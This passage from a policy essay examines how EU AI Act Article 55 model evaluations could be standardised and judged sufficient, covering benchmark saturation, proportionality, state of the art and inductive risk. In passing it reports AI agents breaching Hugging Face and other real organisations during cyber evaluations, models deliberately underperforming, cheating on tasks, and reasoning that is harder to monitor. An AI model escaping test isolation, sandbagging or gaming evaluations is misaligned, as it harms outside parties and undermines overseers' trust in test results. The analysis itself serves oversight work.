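The Commission plans to assess standards against a checklist that would constrain all three kinds. It requires clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and reproducible tests that can demonstrate compliance objectively. A standard that required an "appropriate" number of red-teaming hours would probably fail. The checklist also requires standards to address the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. That could exclude rules on testers' qualifications or working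 days, which the Code uses as examples. But this criterion can't be absolute, because EN 18286 regulates how a company organises its work, as Article 17 requires. Article 55 also governs what a provider does, so a standard on how to carry out an evaluation should be possible.

### Hard questions that standards tend to avoid

Drafting a performance limit is difficult even for high-risk systems. Article 15 of the Act requires them to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Academic analyses have criticised these requirements as vague and found that standards bodies tend to avoid hard questions about what should count as good enough.

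Even the choice of metric can be such a question. Suppose two programs each screen 100 qualified and 100 unqualified job applicants. The first rejects 2 qualified people and lets through 30 unqualified ones, so it is right in 84% of cases. The second makes 10 mistakes of each kind and is right in 90%. The employer may prefer the second, but it is five times as likely to reject a qualified applicant. A standard can specify how to calculate both error rates, but its drafters can't determine from statistics alone how many wasted interviews are as bad as one unfair rejection.

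Experts on a standards committee have good reasons to leave such questions open. They work by consensus, and it is easier to agree on a formula than on how much harm to tolerate. They may also doubt that they have the authority to decide. The Commission's checklist reinforces this caution by instructing drafters to avoid interpreting legal requirements. Choosing an "appropriate" level of accuracy comes close to that.

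The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, thinks the committee can't avoid such choices entirely. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened her inquiry into the AI standards, she wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to address "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. Omitting a limit is also a choice, because it lets each provider set its own.

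For Article 55, the division of labour could be more explicit. A public authority could decide how much help with a given attack is too much, and the standards committee could work out how to measure that help. The committee would still make some value judgements, such as how to weigh a missed danger against a false alarm, but it would no longer have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### A benchmark can expire before the standard is ready

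FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A saturated benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models because they all score close to the maximum.

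That took about 14 months. The first AI Act standard, on quality management, took about 41 months from the Commission's request to its citation, and quality management changes much more slowly than AI testing. The average European standard takes around six years, and a Commission proposal of 6 October 2026 aims to reduce that to four, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). If the Commission requested a standard for Article 55 now, it would arrive at the end of 2030 even at the faster average. A test chosen at the start could have been useless for most of that time.

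FrontierMath isn't a safety test, but some tests of dangerous capabilities are reaching their maximum too, as Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench showed.

A saturated test can no longer be used to compare models, but it may still be valid for checking whether a model has crossed a fixed limit. If a model that can solve half of the eight-hour challenges would let a criminal group attack a power company, that is still true once every new model can solve them all. The provider then knows that it needs safeguards, but it also has to test for the next tier, and the standard may contain no test for that.

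Errors are another reason not to freeze a test set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4. A standard that had adopted the first version would have needed a formal revision to remove the faulty problems.

### A stable protocol with replaceable test sets

The usual proposed solution is to standardise the protocol and keep the test items separate. In driving theory tests, for example, the subjects and the pass mark stay the same for years, while examiners replace questions that have leaked or become outdated.

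For hacking, the standard could define what counts as an eight-hour challenge, how experts check that it can be solved, how many sources the challenges must come from, and how to calculate the result. Another organisation would then write the challenges and replace them when models had seen them or solved them all. This would solve much of the speed problem but create three other problems.

If test items become public, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. For biological risks, the questions and model answers can also be dangerous to publish. But the Court of Justice held in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the ones at issue. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards once it has cited them. Test items in a cited standard might therefore have to be published, so they would need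 to be kept out of it. A provider would then be judged by questions that it couldn't inspect and might find hard to contest. The provider might still see the questions, because a tester who runs a model on the provider's servers sends them there.

Someone has to maintain the test by paying for new items and deciding when to retire old ones. To establish that 240 challenges each take a median expert eight hours, five experts might have to attempt every challenge. That is 9,600 hours of work, or more than five working years, before anyone tests a model. If the providers wrote the items, they could favour tasks their models do badly at, while a public body would have to compete with them for people who understand both hacking and AI.

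There is also a legal difficulty, because the Commission must check that a standard satisfies the law before citing it, but would be approving a protocol without having seen its later test sets. If the Commission had to approve every new set, much of the gain in speed would disappear. It could instead approve the rules for replacing items and have an independent body audit a sample.

**Comparability.** If a model scores 40% on this year's question set and its successor scores 50% on next year's, the successor may be better or the new set may be easier. Testers can check by running the older model on the new set. If it scores 48%, most of the apparent improvement comes from the questions. But the provider may have withdrawn the older model by then, and testers would also have to preserve the surrounding software, because it affects the model's behaviour. The FrontierMath comparison has this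 weakness too, because the 5% and the 97.6% come from different versions of the set. That gap is so large that the change of questions hardly matters, but such a change could easily produce an increase of 5 percentage points, the kind that a non-inferiority test has to detect.

These problems seem manageable for tests with automatic scoring and many similar tasks. They are much worse for studies of how much a model helps people in a laboratory, where one test item can take weeks. For these studies, a standard could probably specify only how the study is designed and how its results are reported.

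### What the drafters could borrow

European bodies often adopt international standards in full instead of writing their own. ISO/IEC TS 4213, for example, describes how to measure the performance of machine-learning classifiers, which sort cases into categories. It could help test an automatic filter for dangerous requests, because experts can label a sample of requests in advance, but it offers little for testing models on open-ended tasks such as breaking into a network.

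The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has produced guidance closer to Article 55. Its draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) explains how to define what an evaluation should measure, choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. A European method standard could turn some of these recommendations into requirements. However, the draft covers only automated benchmarks, not expert red-teaming or uplift studies. NIST's broader *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) explicitly does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

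Testing can also cause harm, for example when an AI agent attacks a real target during an exercise. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reports that in October 2026 NIST and two other US agencies issued voluntary advice on handling such incidents during training or testing. Its ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and a test protocol could include all of them.

Borrowing an international standard works only if it has the same purpose as the law. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, as a possible basis for compliance with Article 17 of the Act. It found that the standard used "risk" in a different sense from the Act and had a different overall objective, so it asked for a new European standard, which became EN 18286. An international standard for model evaluation could be unsuitable for the same reason if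 it dealt with a company's commercial risks rather than harm to the public.

### Common specifications as a fallback

If the standards bodies don't produce an adequate standard, the Commission can write technical requirements itself. Article 41 of the Act calls these common specifications, and following them also gives a presumption of conformity. But the Commission must first have requested a standard, and that request must have failed, for instance because the bodies refused it, missed the deadline or delivered an inadequate text. The Commission seems to have made no request for Article 55, so this fallback isn't yet available for general-purpose models.

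Under the Act's recitals, the Commission should consider a standard's technical complexity before using a delay as grounds for common specifications (Springlex, 2024, unofficial copy). Complexity would be the most likely cause of delay in a standard for model evaluation.

Although the Commission was concerned about the delays, it said in February 2026 that it wasn't planning common specifications for high-risk systems but could fill gaps with guidance. It would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. Its October proposal would clarify when it can use common specifications. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the proposal would also let companies use interim results to support conformity and let other standards organisations contribute in urgent or highly specialised cases. Model evaluation would fit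 that description well. Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal.

Common specifications would be better suited to setting risk limits than to defining test methods. The Commission answers to Parliament, so it can more legitimately decide how much risk the public should bear. But it has fewer people who know how to elicit a new model's full capabilities, so a specification it wrote alone could prescribe a weak test.

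### Who sits on the committee

The people with that knowledge mostly work for AI companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that big technology companies dominated the AI standards committee. It also objected that the public could not see the minutes or find out who the members represented. Anjinho opened her inquiry in September.

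The Commission replied that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards. According to a March 2025 questionnaire it cited, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee. A body representing small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. CEN and CENELEC say that no European work on AI standards has had wider participation. They point to a public website, a newsletter and the public enquiry on each draft.

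A company can pay several specialists to work on a draft for months while a charity's only expert attends the occasional meeting, so a headcount doesn't show who has the most influence. Outsiders can't check the balance either. The Commission said it held no official statistics on participation, and that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

The complainant wanted the committee to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude the companies that build AI systems. That is a good argument against banning members with conflicts, but not against requiring them to disclose those conflicts. The Commission also says it keeps working papers confidential because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC,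 which sell standards, but that reason has little to do with naming the experts' employers.

In a letter in April 2026, the European Ombudsman accepted that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and the efforts at inclusiveness, but considered transparency unresolved (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). In November, she asked the Commission to improve transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

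The measures of October 2025 weaken the public enquiry as a safeguard. If a draft skips the formal vote, the committee addresses enquiry comments only in the next version of the standard. A standard could therefore be published with a serious flaw that a critic pointed out during the enquiry, although the Commission could refuse to cite it.

These conflicts would be more serious in a standard for Article 55, because only a few companies build the most capable models and each would help write the test for its own products. Excluding them would probably produce a test that misses much of what their models can do. Their staff could instead contribute to the test method, with their employers named publicly, while people with no stake in the result choose the test items and the limit.

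## How much testing the law can demand

No harmonised standard yet specifies how much a provider has to test a general-purpose model, so providers and the AI Office have to argue from broader legal concepts. The two most important are the "state of the art" and proportionality. A provider must keep up with the state of the art, so it has to test better, and often more, as methods improve. But the principle of proportionality limits what the AI Office can demand, because EU law forbids measures whose burden clearly outweighs their benefit.

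### What counts as the state of the art

The AI Act uses the term "state of the art" without defining it, and Soder and Prović explain that such wording is deliberately broad, to keep the law from going out of date. Samwald and colleagues define the term in the glossary of the Code's safety chapter, along with a lower standard:

- **Best practice** is whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks at a given time.
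- **State of the art** is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes ...".

Suppose every provider tests for hacking ability with short puzzles, and a university group then publishes a method that uses realistic networks and finds abilities the puzzles miss. The puzzles are best practice because providers accept them, but the university's method may be the state of the art even though no provider uses it yet. Measure 3.2 requires Signatories' evaluations to be at least state of the art.

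Recital (a) of the chapter makes an exception where a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. For example, if a model can't write a working program, a simple programming test might be enough to rule out most cyber risks, without a test on a simulated corporate network. No statistical test can meet this standard if "conclusively" is read literally, because even a very long run without a failure can't exclude rare failures. A more workable reading is that the less advanced method must leave no reasonable doubt.

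The exception also appears only in a recital, which helps to interpret the Measures, and not in Measure 3.2 itself. A Signatory that relies on the exception should therefore write down why the cheaper method was enough. Measure 10.1 already requires Signatories to keep track of their reasons for choosing a method, and the AI Office can ask to see them.

Neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to determine which methods are state of the art or how to settle competing claims, as Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in their memo *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*. They argue that scientific discussion among researchers, civil society and independent experts should establish the state of the art, and that providers' practice alone can't. The Future Society (2026), a think tank that co-wrote the memo, adds in a summary with the same title that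 anyone can advance the state of the art with solid evidence, such as peer review or independent reproduction.

Eder and colleagues propose three criteria for a state-of-the-art method:

- **Availability:** providers can feasibly adopt it now.
- **Proportionality:** it strikes a good balance between effectiveness and burden.
- **Verifiability:** independent experts can check the claims made for it.

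They also propose a three-step process in which someone monitors where current methods fall short, anyone with a better method submits evidence, and the AI Office decides whether that method is the new state of the art. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, would support the AI Office. The Future Society recommends a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details, and points out that it would also inform people outside the companies. The European Commission says that Signatories have already set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently.

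A register could also settle questions of timing. Suppose a better test for biological risks comes out on 1 March and a provider plans to release a model on 10 March. The Code has no transition period, so the provider can't tell whether it must delay the release to run the new test. An entry in the register could give the date from which providers must use the method.

A new method can also affect models already on the market. Under Measure 7.6, a material improvement in evaluation methods can be a reason to update a Model Report if it seriously undermines the provider's case that the risk is acceptable. Testing that was once sufficient can therefore become insufficient even if the model hasn't changed.

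The proportionality criterion could lead people to count costs twice. The AI Office might first exclude a €2 million test from the state of the art as too burdensome. A provider could then argue that the remaining €500,000 test is disproportionate for a company of its size. To avoid this, the AI Office could consider a method's typical cost when it determines the state of the art, and a provider's circumstances only when it applies the requirement.

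### Poor testing by everyone, better testing by one

A standard based on what providers accept would fail if all of them tested badly. Suppose they all measure manipulation by having a model argue with other AI models, and none has checked whether the results predict how people react. The method would count as best practice simply because the providers accept it.

Companies' own documents are weak evidence of good practice for a similar reason. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents for most of the measures in an earlier version of the Code. This suggests that companies consider the measures feasible, but not that the measures work.

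Eder and colleagues propose a reading that addresses part of this problem. Under that reading, if a psychologist outside the industry showed that experiments with people give different results from debates between models, the state of the art would change even if every provider preferred the old method.

The state of the art is a relative standard, so when nobody has a good method, even a poor test can meet it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), evidence on how well risk management practices work in the real world remains limited. METR, for example, considers conventional tests for hidden misbehaviour inadequate. A provider that used the best of these tests would meet the state of the art but still have little evidence that its model is safe. It would have to allow for this in its safety margin or restrict access to the model.

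The opposite case is a single laboratory with a much better method, such as a secret program that finds twice as many jailbreaks as any published one. The laboratory should have to use the program, since it can hardly claim that the program is unavailable, but its competitors can't adopt a method they know nothing about. The Future Society suggests that partial disclosure may be enough when publishing a method would create security problems or make it less effective. For instance, the laboratory could give the program to the AI Office and tell competitors which kinds of attack it uses. Independent experts would still need to check whether the program works as well on other companies' models.

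A laboratory that develops a better testing method is worse off if the method raises the standard only for that laboratory. If it raises the standard for everyone, a rich laboratory may promote an expensive method partly to burden its rivals. Recital (f) of the Code helps somewhat by treating a method that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently as an advance in the state of the art, so a laboratory could gain by finding a cheaper test as well as a more thorough one.

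### The three parts of proportionality

Under EU law, a measure is proportionate if it is suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to model evaluations in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science*. Nine of the 22 authors work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. The European Commission calls the article a significant contribution by the Office's staff but adds that it doesn't commit the Office (*New paper in Science*, 2026). A provider can't rely on it as official guidance, but it is probably the best indication of how the people who will assess Model Reports think about the amount of testing.

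An evaluation is **suitable** if it provides enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest four criteria:

- **Realistic:** it reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information and human error.
- **Sensitive:** it can detect meaningful changes in performance. A test that every model passes tells evaluators little, and so does one that every model fails.
- **Specific:** it measures something that matters for the risk, such as a step in an attack.
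- **Rigorous:** it follows the principles of measurement science, including validity and reliability.

These criteria can conflict. The biology trial was realistic but not very sensitive, because few people completed the core tasks. ExploitBench is specific, but it is no longer sensitive now that Astra has achieved a perfect score.

An evaluation is **necessary** if no less burdensome evaluation is at least as informative. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the evaluation and how much it intrudes on the provider's business, infrastructure or users. An evaluation that needs access to the model's internal workings is more intrusive than one that only sends the model questions.

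**Balancing** means asking whether the burden of an evaluation is clearly excessive for the information it provides. This depends partly on how dangerous the model seems and how certain that estimate is. Mougan and colleagues would also consider the provider's size, how it distributes the model, and whether it caused its own constraints. If a provider announces a release date and then complains that it has no time for a three-week test, the complaint should probably carry little weight.

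Mougan and colleagues illustrate these ideas with a graph of burden against effectiveness. Each point is one possible evaluation, and each evaluation method forms a curve because testers can vary its sample size or tools. The best points from all the curves form a frontier, where testers can get more information only by accepting a greater burden.

Suppose someone could score five evaluations of hacking ability from 0 to 100 for the information they provide:

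| Evaluation | Burden in working days | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 200 multiple-choice questions | 2 | 15 |
| 50 short tasks with automatic scoring | 10 | 45 |
| 50 short tasks with expert scoring | 25 | 45 |
| 60 long tasks | 60 | 75 |
| 600 long tasks | 400 | 82 |

If the minimum for suitability is 30, the multiple-choice questions are unsuitable. Expert scoring of the short tasks isn't necessary, because automatic scoring gives the same information with less work. The other three evaluations are on the frontier, and the AI Office has to choose between them by balancing. Using 60 long tasks instead of the short ones adds 30 points and takes 50 more days. Increasing the number of long tasks from 60 to 600 adds another 7 points and takes another 340 days, which would be hard to justify unless the risk were very serious.

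But nobody has such scores. Mougan and colleagues accept that no single metric can capture how informative an evaluation is, because one test may be more realistic while another gives more precise results. They propose using several metrics, and judgement where the evidence is unclear. They don't set a minimum for how informative an evaluation must be to count as suitable, and they list this as a question for further research.

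The lack of a single scale weakens the necessity test in particular. The more qualities people compare, the more likely each evaluation is to be better than the others in some respect. Few evaluations are then strictly unnecessary, so most of the decision depends on balancing.

### Three evaluations of hacking ability

This happens in Mougan and colleagues' own example. In their scenario, an attacker uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing evaluation methods:

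| Method | Main features | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Points the model to code in which the testers have planted flaws | Low |
| BountyBench | Includes tasks from different stages of an attack, under conditions closer to those of real experts | Higher, because testers must set up several systems |
| CyberGym | Has the largest and most varied set of flaws, and realistic tests from discovery to exploitation | Apparently the highest |

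Mougan and colleagues treat all three methods as suitable, although none covers every kind of cyber-attack. They also find that each can reach a level of effectiveness that neither of the others can match with less burden. The necessity test therefore rules out some versions of each method, but no method entirely.

They don't say which one the AI Office should require, because the choice would depend on the model and its context. The Office could, for example, require HonestCyberEval by default, and BountyBench or CyberGym if there were signs of higher risk.

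HonestCyberEval gives the model hints that a real attacker wouldn't have, but it still qualifies as suitable because a model that can't exploit a flaw even when shown the relevant code is unlikely to find and exploit one by itself. A success is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone, because the model may have depended on the hints.

### Starting with cheap tests

Mougan and colleagues base a general rule on this difference. Evaluators begin with tests that need few resources, such as multiple-choice questions, and can stop if the model clearly fails. If the results are inconclusive, suggest a higher risk or are close to the maximum score, evaluators move on to more demanding tests. They continue until they have enough confidence in their estimate of the risk.

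Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model can carry out a certain attack. Suppose also that capable models pass a simplified test 98% of the time, and incapable ones pass it half the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is capable falls to about 1%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 33%, and the evaluators need a harder test. About 40% of models would fail the simplified test, and evaluators could stop testing those models there.

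How much a low-cost first test saves depends on its quality. If a poor setup makes capable models fail 20% of the time instead of 2%, a failure still leaves a 9% chance that the model is capable. A model that deliberately underperforms would cause the same problem. Evaluators should therefore put some effort into elicitation even at the first step, or they may stop testing because of a software bug.

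Stepwise testing also saves little with the most advanced models, because they will usually pass the simple tests. It is more useful for smaller models and for risks where even the best models are still weak.

Mougan and colleagues say their approach is consistent with Measure 1.2 of the Code, which requires Signatories to run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life. These can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigour and elicitation. The provider chooses when to run them, for example after a certain amount of training computation or before giving more people access, and has to justify these trigger points in its Framework. Depending on the results, the provider then broadens or deepens its assessment or carries out a full one.

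But the Code requires the provider to complete a full risk assessment before it places the model on the market, whatever the light tests show. The provider therefore can't release a model just because the model failed a few multiple-choice questions. It can reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and recital (a) may allow it to use a simpler method within the full assessment. After release, light tests, monitoring and reports of serious incidents can show that the provider needs to test further.

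Measure 1.2 doesn't specify which result should lead to more testing. A provider could decide this beforehand, for instance by planning to run its long hacking tasks once a model solves 10% of the short ones. Otherwise, staff who want to avoid a delay can call a worrying result inconclusive and stop testing.

When to stop testing is just as unsettled. Mougan and colleagues don't set a fixed value for "enough confidence" in their proposal, and they conclude that the final choice requires a normative judgement. A complete testing goal would fill this gap because it fixes the required confidence in advance.

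### When testing causes harm

More testing isn't always safer, because thorough testers may need a version of the model without safeguards or access to its internal workings. Each person with that access is another possible source of a leak. Appendix 3.4 of the Code therefore requires Signatories to consider the security risks of giving evaluation teams deeper access and to protect the model accordingly.

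Tests can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR later investigated the incident. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. On 31 August, it reported that it had since halted external cyber evaluations.

The proportionality test does not account well for such incidents. Mougan and colleagues define an evaluation's burden by its cost and by how much it interferes with the provider and its users. A break-in at an unrelated company would not count as a burden under that definition, although it may be the most serious harm the evaluation causes. The definition should include expected harm to third parties.

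Including it would also change how evaluators move to harder tests. A realistic hacking test may need long runs, powerful tools and a network that resembles the internet, and these also make an escape more harmful. A test that is safe for a weak model may be unsafe for a stronger one. Before each harder test, the provider should therefore check that its isolation would hold against a model that has the abilities being tested.

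Halting tests reduces this danger but leaves the provider with less information. If the provider needs the missing results to show that a model's risks are acceptable, Measure 4.2 doesn't allow it to release the model until it has them. The provider might instead test on a simulated network with no outside connection and account for the lost realism in its safety margin.

An accident during testing can also be reportable, because the Code's duty to report serious incidents covers a model's whole life. If a Signatory's model causes a serious cybersecurity breach, the Signatory normally has to send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that the model was involved.

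### Complaints about burden and the precautionary reply

Providers have complained mostly about detailed requirements that don't seem to improve safety, such as the target for engineering hours, which was later dropped. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge in the Code's recitals that assessing and mitigating systemic risk takes significant time and resources.

Some parts of an evaluation cost far more than others. In the earlier example of an attack on an electricity distributor, 240 attempts at €200 each would cost €48,000 in computation. The 9,600 hours of expert work needed to establish how difficult the challenges are would cost much more. Delaying release by several weeks could cost a large provider more than either.

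Providers can reduce some of this burden by sharing methods and infrastructure, as recital (e) encourages. If eight providers split the 9,600 hours equally, each would supply 1,200. But any mistakes in the shared challenges would affect all eight providers' tests, so each provider should still do some testing of its own.

Cost is a stronger objection for small companies. Soder and Prović report that the Code's drafters expected the safety chapter to cover only 5 to 15 providers at any time, but some of those may be much smaller than Google or Microsoft. Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden against a provider's size. But a model's danger doesn't depend on how many people its developer employs, so a small company with a very capable model may need to test as much as a large one.

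The Code mostly avoids this problem by reducing paperwork for smaller companies instead of lowering the standard of their evaluations. These companies can include less detail in their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for support with external evaluations. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the Digital Omnibus extended the Act's exemptions for small and medium-sized enterprises to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps.

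The main reply to complaints about the burden of testing is the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a serious risk before the scientific evidence is complete. Recital (g) of the Code gives the principle an important role where there isn't enough good data for a full assessment. Mougan and colleagues think the principle is a considerable reason to continue evaluations until evaluators are adequately confident. The Future Society argues that uncertain or elevated risks can justify more demanding measures even if they cost more.

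But precaution can't justify unlimited testing, because some uncertainty always remains. A simplified calculation shows how the two principles might work together. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a dangerous ability that would cause €500 million of damage after release. Each further test costs €1 million and has a 50% chance of finding the ability if it exists, and finding it prevents the damage.

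The expected benefit of one test is 2% × 50% × €500 million, or €5 million. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the ability exists falls to about 1%, so the next test is worth only about €2.5 million:

| Test, if all earlier ones found nothing | Expected benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First | €5 million | €1 million |
| Second | €2.5 million | €1 million |
| Third | €1.3 million | €1 million |
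| Fourth | €0.64 million | €1 million |
| Seventh | €0.08 million | €1 million |

On a strict comparison of costs and benefits, the provider should stop after three tests. But proportionality forbids only a burden that clearly outweighs the benefit, so the AI Office could probably still demand the fourth test, while the seventh would cost more than twelve times its expected benefit. British safety law similarly requires companies to reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". The legal article *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* draws on that approach and relates the Act's obligations to how severe and uncertain a risk is.

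If the possible damage were €5 billion instead, six tests would be worth their cost. Ten times the damage would justify only twice as many tests, because each clean result makes the next test less valuable. The calculation assumes that each test has an independent chance of finding the ability. If all the tests share a weakness, such as a poor harness, the later ones are worth much less, and the provider should change its method before it pays for another test.

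Most of the damage would fall on other people. A provider that considered only its own likely losses, perhaps €50 million in fines and lost customers, would find that even the first test was worth only €500,000 and would not run it. This is a good reason not to let providers do the balancing alone.

The 2% and the €500 million are invented, and for a new kind of risk it may be impossible to estimate such figures even to within a factor of ten. Precaution then supports using the higher plausible estimates, at least until better evidence is available. Precaution doesn't always require more tests, because a provider that can't resolve its doubts at a reasonable cost can instead limit who has access to the model.

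## Who decides that testing was sufficient

Weighing the costs and benefits of more testing requires estimating how likely harm is and how much damage it would do, and deciding whose losses count. People who agree on the test results can still disagree about these, so whether testing is judged sufficient depends partly on who decides. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether anyone can make such a decision on technical grounds alone.

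### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that it forces scientists to make value judgements as part of their work. Applied to the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, his argument runs as follows:

1. Evidence never proves the claim completely.
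2. To accept the claim, testers therefore have to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. Judging how bad a mistake would be is a value judgement.
5. Testers who accept the claim have therefore made a value judgement.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Almost everyone would want much stronger evidence about the drug.

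The first premise is hard to deny for AI models, because a failed search never completely rules out an ability. The third is the crux, and a simple calculation supports it. Let p be the probability, after testing, that the model has the ability. Let H be the harm from releasing a model that has it, and C the cost of holding back a model that doesn't. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if:

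> p × H < (1 − p) × C, and therefore p < C / (C + H)

Suppose testing has reduced p to 5%, and holding back a harmless model would cost €5 million. A provider that counts only its own likely losses of €50 million can release the model if p is below about 9%, so it has tested enough. An authority that accepts the same evidence but counts €500 million of damage to the public needs p to be below about 1%, so it would ask for more tests.

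If p were 0.1%, both would release the model, and if it were 30%, neither would. Whether testing was sufficient therefore depends on the value judgement only for results in between.

Gabbrielle Johnson extends the argument to machine learning in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2023). Her main example is software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It can wrongly label someone as high risk or miss someone who will commit another crime, and its developers must weigh one error against the other. Johnson concludes that values enter the design of the software, not just the data and the decisions people base on its output. Values also enter the design of an automatic grader that screens a model's answers for dangerous content, because its developers must choose how many harmless answers it may flag for each dangerous one it catches.

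### Reporting probabilities instead of conclusions

Richard Jeffrey objected in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report how probable a claim is and let others decide what to do, without accepting or rejecting the claim themselves. He also pointed out that a single verdict can't suit everyone who relies on it. A doctor who wonders whether a polio vaccine is safe for a child has more at stake than a vet with the same question about a monkey.

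This objection fits general-purpose models well, because a provider might offer the same model to the public and to a small group of monitored researchers. Testers would report the 5% figure, and the provider and the authority would each apply their own limit.

Rudner had anticipated the objection, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the claim that the probability is 5%, and could be wrong about that too. His argument isn't decisive, because people can give an estimate and explain how uncertain it is without treating it as settled.

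Heather Douglas makes a stronger case in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), which examines research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists who looked at the same rat liver slides in different years counted different numbers of tumours. Counting a borderline slide as a tumour makes an unnecessary restriction more likely but an undetected danger less likely. Such judgements shape the data before anyone calculates a probability.

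AI testers face the same problem when experts grade a borderline answer about growing a pathogen, or when testers decide how to score refusals. METR published a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol under each way of treating cheating, as Jeffrey's view would recommend, but no tester can publish a separate result for every choice made during testing. Jeffrey's proposal also doesn't settle when to stop collecting evidence, because before testers can report an estimate after three weeks, someone has to decide that they don't need a fourth.

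Jeffrey's advice is still a good rule for writing Model Reports, because readers with different values can draw their own conclusions if providers give probabilities and alternative scores. But a code also has to establish who sets the required confidence and who may end the testing. Otherwise, whoever is running the tests will make those judgements.

### The provider

Under the Code, the provider is the first to judge whether testing was sufficient. It knows the model best and can quickly order more tests, but it also profits from an early release and would bear only part of the harm from a mistake.

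The Code regulates how providers organise such decisions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret these rules, lists four responsibilities that a provider must assign under Measure 8.1: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Under Measure 8.2, the people assigned these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

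An official can therefore find out who was responsible for a risk, but not necessarily who decided to stop testing for it. A provider could make that clear by having the risk's owner sign the testing goal in advance and having the person responsible for assurance confirm afterwards that the tests met it.

The Code also requires the provider to justify its acceptance criteria and its conclusion that the risks are acceptable. Martino Lena objects that the Code lets providers decide what counts as an adequate justification and how much to justify. A provider can therefore comply while disclosing little about its value judgements or presenting them as technical necessities.

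She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's lifecycle where such judgements are unavoidable. It could follow the stages in the Code, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. Providers would have to state what they decided at each point and which principles they applied, but the taxonomy wouldn't prescribe the decision. The AI Office could then compare providers, ask why one regularly differs from the rest, and challenge its choices.

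One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the model's underlying alignment (how well its aims match its developers' intentions) as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. Better science could measure the loss but could not settle how much of it OpenAI should tolerate.

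A taxonomy entry on the end of testing might include questions about which stopping rule the provider used, when it chose the rule, who approved it, and whether the provider was more concerned about missing a danger or delaying a harmless model. A provider that had already thought about these questions could answer them quickly. But providers could also learn to answer with stock phrases, or make up a principle after the decision, though dated records would make the latter harder.

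The proposal doesn't settle who is right. A provider could openly admit giving little weight to harm to outsiders, and the taxonomy alone wouldn't stop it. Martino Lena accepts this limit because she thinks it too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards when the technology changes so fast. She may be right about standards for whole models, but she seems too pessimistic about individual choices. A regulator could require 95% confidence for a particular claim without knowing what next year's models will be able to do.

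### External evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires Signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience in evaluating models and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect any confidential business information they need to see.

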